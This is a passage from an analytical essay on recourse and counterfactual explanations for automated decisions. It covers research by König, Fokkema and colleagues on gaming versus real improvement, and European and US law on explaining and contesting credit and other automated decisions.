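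König and colleagues imagine a hospital that screens visitors who have no recent Covid test. Half the visitors are vaccinated, and 91 per cent of them are free of Covid, compared with 9 per cent of the unvaccinated. Symptoms appear in 95 per cent of infected visitors and 5 per cent of the rest. A model trained on such data admits everyone without symptoms and refuses everyone with them.

Out of 2,000 visitors, the model would on average refuse 1,000, of whom 950 are infected. The easiest way for them to get in is to suppress their symptoms, for instance with cough drops. If all 1,000 do this, the model admits them all, and the share of these people it classifies correctly falls from 95 per cent to 5 per cent.

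The cough drops work just as well for the 950 infected visitors as for the 50 whom the hospital turned away by mistake. The fact that the drops work therefore cannot show a visitor which group she is in, although a Covid test could.

People who game a model are not necessarily dishonest, since they may only have followed the advice they got. König and colleagues add that gaming can be justified when a model is used for a morally questionable purpose.

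### Advice that aims at real improvement

A hospital could discourage gaming by making its model rely less on symptoms, but symptoms are highly informative, so the model would become less accurate. König and colleagues change the advice instead. Their method, improvement-focused causal recourse, recommends the cheapest action a for which

P(Y_after = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ γ.

Here x is the person's present features, Y_after = 1 means the real outcome is good after the action, and γ is the confidence she wants. The notation do(a) means that she carries out the action a. Her chance of a good outcome after changing her features may differ from that of people who already had those features. For example, people without symptoms are usually free of Covid, but suppressing symptoms does not cure anyone.

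Take an unvaccinated visitor with symptoms, and set γ at 0.95. The method has three steps.

1. It infers what it can about her hidden circumstances. In this invented world, vaccination status determines who is infected, except for 9 per cent of people in whom the usual effect is reversed. She is almost certainly infected, as one would expect of an unvaccinated person, so there is a 99.5 per cent chance that she is not one of the exceptions.
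2. It changes her status to vaccinated and leaves her hidden circumstances as they were.
3. It recalculates the outcome, which gives a 99.5 per cent chance that she would be free of Covid.

The method therefore recommends vaccination, even though König and colleagues assume that it takes five times as much effort as suppressing symptoms. Vaccination does not cure an existing infection, so the advice makes sense only for a later visit. If the hospital knew which features affect which, but not exactly how, it would have to use the average for all vaccinated people, which is 91 per cent and falls short of the target.

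The method does little to help vaccinated visitors with symptoms, because they have no obvious improvement left to make. About 131 of the 2,000 visitors are in this group, and about 45 of them do not have Covid. Those 45 make up nearly all of the hospital's 50 wrong refusals, so visitors in this group need a way to contest the decision.

Real improvement does not automatically bring approval, because the model may fail to notice it. König and colleagues prove that if the model's estimates remain accurate on average after the action, the chance of approval is at least

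(γ − τ)/(1 − τ).

When γ is 0.95, the guarantee is 90 per cent for a lender with a threshold τ of 0.5 and 75 per cent for one with a threshold of 0.8.

They compared their method with ordinary counterfactual explanations on four simulated data sets, using 10 runs with 200 people each. One simulated employer looked for senior programmers using experience, education and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

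| Simulated hiring | Counterfactual explanations | Improvement-focused advice (γ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted after following the advice | 100% | 98% |
| Actually qualified afterwards | 0% | 98% |
| Accepted by retrained models of similar accuracy | 76% | 98% |
| Average effort (arbitrary units) | 1.3 | 11.2 |

The counterfactual advice was only to polish a GitHub profile. The improvement-focused method's advice was to get a degree or more experience, which took over eight times the effort. Gaming sometimes worked even after the model changed. In a more detailed Covid simulation, retrained models still accepted everyone who had followed the counterfactual advice, although none of those people had improved.

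The main obstacle is that somebody has to know what causes what. König and colleagues acknowledge that such knowledge is rarely available, and that in hiring it may not even be clear what outcome the employer is trying to predict.

### When many people follow the same advice

Advice can also stop working because people take it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, call advice performative when following it changes the data used to train the next version of the model. If an employer rewards GitHub activity and applicants start using tools that generate it automatically, a retrained model will no longer treat this activity as a sign of skill, and people who acted on the old advice will have wasted their time.

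They tested this with college admissions data, using a model that predicted first-year grades. When they retrained the model on a mixture of old and new applicants, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80 per cent among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice, but did not change among those who had followed improvement-focused advice. They had deliberately made gaming the model easier than improving, so the result shows that such a fall is possible but not that it is typical.

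Even advice to make a real improvement can be self-defeating. In another of their examples, half of all applicants have a degree. Each applicant has a level of autonomy between 0 and 1 that the employer cannot see. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among those without one, only the qualified are.

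The employer accepts people who are more likely than not to be qualified. That includes everyone with a degree, since 55 per cent of them are qualified. The employer refuses only people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity, and none of them are qualified, so every refusal is correct.

Suppose all the refused applicants get degrees. The degree qualifies about 18 per cent of them, those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55. On paper they look the same as everyone else with a degree. The employer then retrains its model on 800 earlier applicants and 200 returning ones.

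| | With a degree | Qualified |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier applicants | 400 | 220 |
| Returning applicants | 200 | 36 |
| Together | 600 | 256 |

Only 43 per cent of people with a degree are now qualified, so the new model refuses all of them, including those who had a degree from the start. The original refusals were all correct, although an applicant who returns and is refused again may well feel that the first refusal was a sham.

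König and colleagues prove that, if no hidden factor influences more than one of the variables, advice can defeat itself in this way for only two reasons. Either the advice is to change something that is only an effect of being qualified, or the model or the advice relied on such an effect. The second reason applies to the degree example. König and colleagues advise institutions to recommend only changes that can make a person better qualified.

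Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise, so that an applicant who makes the suggested change gets the loan even if the model has changed since. This would protect people who relied on the advice, but if the advice did not lead to real improvement, the institution would have to make decisions it knew were wrong. The hospital, for example, would have to admit 950 infected people. A lender that keeps such a promise is being fair to the applicant, but its approval is not evidence that she was a good risk when it refused her.

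### Whether offering recourse leads to more mistakes

Even when applicants really improve, the number of wrong decisions can increase. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) studies a classifier that makes as few errors as possible, and so approves people only if their chance of a good outcome is at least 50 per cent. If it refuses someone with a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome, the refusal has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If she follows the advice and improves just enough to be approved, her chance of a good outcome rises to 50 per cent, but the approval also has a 50 per cent chance of being wrong.

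They prove that offering recourse to refused people always increases the error rate of such a classifier if people stop at the decision boundary. In one example with two bell-shaped groups, the error rate rises from just over 10 per cent to 31 per cent if everyone who was refused really improves, and to 50 per cent if they change only their recorded features.

Experiments on real data mostly gave the same result. On American census records, the error rate of a logistic regression rose from 21 to 30 per cent with the search method of Wachter and colleagues. Exceptions included a boosted tree model whose error rate fell from 15 to 5 per cent. Nobody in these data had followed any advice, so Fokkema and colleagues used a separate model to estimate what would have happened if they had.

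The theorem is less worrying for lenders than it sounds, because they usually have higher thresholds. If someone improves from a 60 to an 80 per cent chance of repaying and so meets a threshold of 80 per cent, the chance of a wrong decision about her falls from 60 to 20 per cent. For someone who starts at a 10 per cent chance of repaying, it rises from 10 to 20 per cent. If the improvement is real, the lender loses nothing on average either way, since at the threshold its interest just covers its expected losses. The people who default may well be worse off than if the lender had refused them.

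A lender that knows it will have to offer recourse can also prepare for it. Fokkema and colleagues consider a lender that expects everyone within a certain distance of the boundary to take its advice. The lender can tighten the boundary by that distance, so that it approves exactly the people it would have approved without recourse. Fewer borrowers then default if the changes people make are real, but if the changes are only cosmetic, recourse burdens everyone without benefiting anyone.

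In both cases, the lender at first refuses some people whose chance of repaying was already high enough. Refusing them was wrong by the lender's original standard, and they have a route to approval only because the lender raised its threshold for approval in advance. An applicant could not tell this from the advice.

### What people do when they receive an explanation

Explanations may make people less inclined to appeal. A November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, described a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group received an explanation of how the AI worked, another received an explanation of how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received none. Participants answered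 on seven-point scales.

| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI works) or 4.33 (how it reached this result) |

The researchers found that explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel that the court respected them. Feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72 per cent of the effect.

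Whether fewer appeals are a good thing depends on who stops appealing. Suppose a court makes 1,000 adverse rulings, 100 of them wrong, and half of the people affected would appeal if given no explanation. The court then hears 500 appeals, 50 of them against wrong rulings. If explanations reduce the total to 380, those could still include most of the 50 appeals against wrong rulings, or only a few of them.

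| | Appeals against wrong rulings | Appeals against correct rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Explanations help people recognise errors | 80 | 300 | 380 |
| Explanations merely reassure everyone | 38 | 342 | 380 |

In the second row, the court has less work and corrects more errors. In the third, 12 people who would have appealed against a wrong ruling now accept it. To tell these outcomes apart, researchers would have to give participants a mixture of correct and wrong decisions and count the appeals against each kind. Average trust and average intention to appeal cannot show which outcome has occurred. Also, people who imagine losing a case may not behave like people who have lost one.

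Evidence from real cases is scarce. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the British justice system, found no study of how AI-assisted processes affected the people whose cases they sorted, advised on or decided.

Perceived fairness does not show whether a refusal was correct either. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) describes a crowdsourced experiment with a loan scenario that varied whether people received an explanation, whether a human oversaw the decision and whether people could appeal. Explanations and the option to appeal both made the process seem fairer. The experiment found no evidence that human oversight did, although a later study in the same dissertation found that human intervention had a positive effect. A lender could therefore seem fairer by explaining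 its refusals, even if they were incorrect.

Interviews give some idea of what people would want to challenge. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) spoke to 21 people who had rented out their homes. They asked each to imagine that a system designed for Amsterdam had flagged them for illegal holiday rental. The system estimates the risk of illegal rental after someone reports an address, but the city had not put it into use.

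The participants wanted information to help them understand the decision and do something about it. They also wanted to discuss it with officials and outside advisers, get support from other people in the same position, and know who was responsible. Yurrita and colleagues note that in earlier research, people objected to a system's goals or to automating the decision at all. Explanations that cover only the output can make such objections harder to raise. Someone who thinks the city should not score households gains little from learning which change to her file would have lowered her score.

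## What the law asks of explanations and of challenges

The EU's highest court has accepted that telling a person how different data would have changed the result can be a good explanation, and EU law lets people contest fully automated decisions. But under the European and American rules discussed here, the fact that slightly different data would have changed a decision is not a ground for reversing it. For example, none of these rules requires a lender to approve someone because it would have approved a slightly different application.

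### Two rights under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 permits such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) entitles the person at least to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) separately entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

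Article 22(3) sets no threshold of evidence for contesting a decision. Read literally, it lets a refused applicant have a human review her case without a flip or any other proof. Huang and Grote's triggering standard would require more. The article also sets no standard for reversal, so the reviewer has to take one from elsewhere, such as the lender's own policy or discrimination law.

Article 22(4) of the GDPR comes closest to a rule about a particular kind of counterfactual, because it forbids, with some exceptions, basing these decisions on sensitive data such as ethnic origin or health. If changing only the recorded ethnicity reverses a refusal, that is evidence of a breach, however far apart the two inputs are. Sex and age are not on the GDPR's list of sensitive data, so a complaint about their use has to rely on other laws.

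### Who has to explain a credit score

Lenders often buy a score from a credit bureau, which can then argue that it made no decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this defence in December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau (C-634/21). The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to deal with the person, according to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a later opinion for the same court (Richard de la Tour, 2024). The bureau must then give that person the explanation required for such a decision.

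She still needs an actual decision to complain about. In a case before the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's supreme administrative court, a mail-order company had looked up a man's score in 2019. A lower court found that the company might use such scores to refuse payment by invoice or instalments, and ordered the bureau to give an explanation. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the ruling in June 2026 because the lower court had established only that such a decision was possible, not that anyone had made one about him. Someone who only wants to learn how a bureau would treat her in future therefore has no claim under Article 15(1)(h), at least in Austria.

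Proving that a score was decisive can also be hard, since the customer rarely sees how the bank decided. In *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (LG Bayreuth, 2025), a regional court in Bavaria made this easier. The claimant had to show that a particular company had turned her down, but the court then presumed that a company that pays for scores had relied on them, unless the bureau could prove otherwise.

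### A telephone contract for €10 a month

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union, is the leading case on what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic of the assessment. The bureau objected that the logic was a trade secret, and told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

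In 2019 a federal court ruled that the bureau had broken the GDPR. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had already received enough information, although the bureau had told her nothing more. She went to court again. By then the bureau had disclosed a score to her that indicated very good credit, which did not match the assessment that had lost her the contract.

The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what CK needed. The expert's list included

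- the data about her that the bureau had used,
- the mathematical formula,
- the value she had received for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The intervals would have been more useful to her than any single counterfactual explanation. In an invented example, a bureau adds up points and an operator requires 60. A customer has 55, including 5 for having lived at her address for less than two years. People who have lived at theirs for two to five years get 12, so she can work out that a longer stay would have brought her to 62. She can do the same for every other factor and find every change that would have reversed the decision under the model, instead of only the one that the bureau selected.

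The expert also wanted a way to check that the information was true, so the bureau was to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. According to Richard de la Tour, the list had to cover at least 25 comparable cases and could not be anonymised. If the formula reproduced those people's scores, CK could be fairly confident that the bureau had used it, but she would still not know whether it accurately predicted who pays their telephone bill.

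### How the Court of Justice answered

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them express their view and contest the decision, so the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough.

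The Court's most important remark for counterfactual explanations was its suggestion that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK to what extent "a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. The Court's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which is not binding, is slightly more favourable, stating that such information "could in particular be appropriate".

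This supports the use of counterfactuals as explanations, but only as an option that a national court may accept. The Court did not require the variation to be small, or the explanation to report the smallest change that would alter the result. It also did not suggest that a different result for varied data would count against the original decision.

A counterfactual explanation might have done little to help CK. The bureau could have told her, truthfully, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address longer. But that would not have explained why it had sent her a very good score and the operator a bad one. This mismatch was her best reason to suspect an error, and the Court held that the bureau had to explain it.

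The Court did not adopt the expert's proposal for comparison scores. CK could check whether the data about her were correct by using the general right of access to her data, which Article 15 grants separately from the right to an explanation. If checking the bureau's account required other people's data or trade secrets, the bureau had to give these to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much CK could see. A judge in Vienna could therefore examine the comparison scores even if CK never saw them. The Court also ruled out an Austrian provision that denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

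Richard de la Tour, as advocate general, had advised the Court to go further. He agreed that CK had no right to the algorithm and, in general, no right to other people's data, although anonymised examples might help her. But he would have required the bureau to give her enough information to verify that the explanation was accurate and that the stated method led to the result. The Court did not require this. The bureau must describe what it actually did, but CK has to rely on an authority or a judge to check whether that description is accurate.

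The same gap affects counterfactual explanations, because the Court did not give applicants the access to the model they would need to check one.

### German courts on entries and weights

Two months after that judgment, LG Bayreuth ordered a credit bureau to state, for each item of data it had used about the claimant, what her score would have been without that item. This is very like a set of counterfactuals. The claimant had applied to several banks for loans of around €2,500 to €3,000, and all of them had refused her.

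It added a rule that the bureau must group similar items that make no difference individually and give the score without the whole group. Suppose two unpaid bills are on file and either is enough to lower a score from 80 to 55. Removing one bill leaves the score at 55, so testing one item at a time would make it look as if neither mattered. Removing both brings the score back to 80. The rule solves this problem only for items of the same kind, and a bill and a frequent change of address could also hide each other's effect.

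LG Bayreuth's approach does not depend on distance. A bankruptcy has to appear on the list beside trivial items, even though deleting it may be a huge change to the file. The claimant can then check the list for an item that is false or that the bureau should not have used.

The court granted her information and €3,000 for non-material harm, after she described feeling like an outcast. It did not grant her a loan or a new score. It also refused to declare the scoring unlawful in general, because that claim was not tied to a particular score sent to a particular company.

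In October 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered the question in four cases against SCHUFA. Its written judgments, described in Rijo (2026), *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court*, set aside the rulings against SCHUFA and sent all four cases back to a court in Dresden. The reasoning nevertheless helps future claimants. If a company's decision to accept or reject a customer depended on the score, SCHUFA must explain its rating for every type of data and the relative weight each rating carried. It cannot avoid this duty by making a general claim of business secrecy. The judges also named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much proof from consumers.

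The Dresden court must now examine each score separately, and the claimants must rewrite two parts of their requests that were too vague. The judges doubted whether the right to an explanation covers the "base score", which SCHUFA calculates only for consumers themselves. Their doubt fits the Austrian view that the right depends on an actual decision.

The types of data in these cases are broad, such as past payment defaults, recent credit applications and the length of someone's credit history. Learning how they were weighed does not tell a borrower what change would have reversed the decision. If she hears that defaults counted heavily against her and her short credit history only slightly, she knows which part of her file to check first, but not whether one default fewer would have been enough. The entry-by-entry list from Bayreuth would let her find that out if she also knew the lender's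 threshold.

### Newer European rules

Borrowers have had a more specific right since 20 November 2026, when the rules of the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225) began to apply. Under Article 18(8), a consumer whose creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing can demand human intervention from the lender. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance to give her view, and a review of both the assessment and the loan decision. The processing need not be fully automated, so the lender still has this duty if an employee approves the model's output.

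This right to a review creates no presumption in the borrower's favour. Article 18 also allows a lender to grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet her obligations. A reviewer who discovers that a nearly identical application would have passed cannot approve the loan for that reason alone, but needs grounds for thinking that this borrower will repay. If the comparison shows that the other application would be approved by mistake, the directive points towards refusing both. But the assessment must use relevant and accurate information, so a borrower with a false record has a firm basis for her complaint.

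Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The affected person can ask for an explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide this right, and it does not include a right to have the decision reviewed or reversed. The Act's rules for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027.

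In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to justify full automation. The proposal would leave the right to contest a decision in Article 22(3) unchanged, so more people might depend on that right, although the standard for a successful challenge is still undefined.

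### Principal reasons in the United States

American law relies on requirements to give reasons instead of a general right to contest decisions. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can request them. A statement that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also says that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the lender can write "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

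The commentary describes two acceptable ways to pick the reasons in a scoring system. The first compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, and reports the factors on which she fell furthest short. The second compares her with all applicants. An invented example of the first method, with a pass mark of 60, shows how a principal reason can differ from a counterfactual.

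| Factor | Her points | Average for people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| Time in current job | 15 | 14 | none |
| Existing debts | 25 | 24 | none |
| Total | 50 | 60 | 10 |

The lender would report income as the principal reason. But if one more year in her job would earn her another 10 points, the easiest way to reverse the decision would be to wait a year, even though she already did better on time in the job than the average person who just passed. Both the reason and the counterfactual are true, because the reason compares her with other people, while the counterfactual describes what would have changed her own result.

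A counterfactual is more useful to an applicant seeking recourse, because a principal reason such as "income" does not show how much more she would need. The principal reason has one advantage if she wants to contest the refusal, because the commentary specifies how a lender may choose it, whereas a lender offering counterfactuals can choose among many. She cannot learn from either whether people with her features repay.

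In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that a lender could not excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm. In 2023 it added that lenders could not just tick the closest item on a sample form if that was not the real reason. The agency withdrew this guidance in May 2025. The regulation stayed in force, so lenders must still give specific reasons, but they have less official guidance on what counts as specific when a model has thousands of inputs.

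Regulation B does not require a lender to reconsider after giving its reasons. A borrower whose credit report is wrong can dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and the credit bureau must then investigate. Colorado's 2024 AI Act (SB 24-205) went further, combining a statement of principal reasons with an opportunity to correct wrong data and to appeal, with human review where technically feasible. A newer Colorado law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

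### Does the right to contest require more than an explanation?

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that lenders cannot satisfy the right to contest a decision just by supplying counterfactuals or similar explanations, because these do not give people sufficient grounds to overturn it. They think the GDPR arguably entitles people to the data used about them, a way to test how the model would respond to different inputs, a report on whether equally good models disagree about them, and a chance to submit further evidence.

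They base the last of these on the right to express one's point of view. They derive what-if access and the report on disagreement from the right to an explanation, which they read as covering any evidence that helps a person understand how the decision was reached. They also cite recital 71, part of the GDPR's preamble, which calls on organisations to correct inaccurate data and minimise the risk of errors. They argue that the right to contest could become meaningless without such information.

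They are right that an explanation alone is not enough, but there is a simpler legal reason than the one they give. Under Article 22(3), the person must be able to obtain human intervention, be heard and contest the decision, and the list does not include an explanation. LG Bayreuth found that the bureau in its case was breaking Article 22(3) because it had no procedure for any of the three. The bureau did let people dispute and correct individual items of data, but the court held that this was something different.

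The four proposals differ in legal support. The right to access one's own data is well established. The chance to submit further evidence also has a strong basis, since a right to express a view would mean little if the lender could ignore the borrower's evidence. A borrower with good rent records can reasonably expect the reviewer to read them.

A right to what-if access is more doubtful. The Court of Justice's remark about varied data shows that answers to what-if queries can be part of a good explanation. But a lender could comply by choosing a few informative variations itself, and nothing in the judgment gives the applicant the right to choose them. Lenders can also object that queries would reveal trade secrets, and an authority or court then has to weigh the lender's interests against the applicant's. Applicants may therefore have their best legal argument for what-if access in individual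 disputes, where a judge could order the lender to run particular inputs.

The GDPR gives the least support to a right to learn about other models. The Court defined the explanation as covering the procedure and principles *actually applied* to the person's data. If a lender used one model, the 99 others it might have trained were not applied to anyone. Recital 71 does not easily supply such a right, because recitals guide the interpretation of a regulation but do not create duties. The Court relied on that recital when it recognised a right to an explanation, but it was interpreting a right that Article 15 already contained.

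Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals could be expensive. A lender would have to train several models that all meet its standards of fairness and accountability, and respond to any evidence applicants sent in. But they question whether a lender that cannot support people who want to contest its decisions should automate those decisions at all.

Even under a narrower reading of the GDPR, the right to contest can still have value, because the applicant does not have to prove the error by herself. The human reviewer can open the file, correct an entry, rerun the model and compare the case with those of earlier borrowers, without disclosing anyone's data. The value of the right depends largely on whether reviewers do this or just look at the score and confirm it, and Article 22(3) does not specify what they must examine.

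A flip therefore has a modest use in a legal challenge. The applicant who asked for 1,344 could ask the reviewer why the lender would have approved 1,382. If the reviewer had no good answer, the lender would find it hard to claim that a human had properly considered her objection, though Article 22 would still not oblige it to approve her loan.
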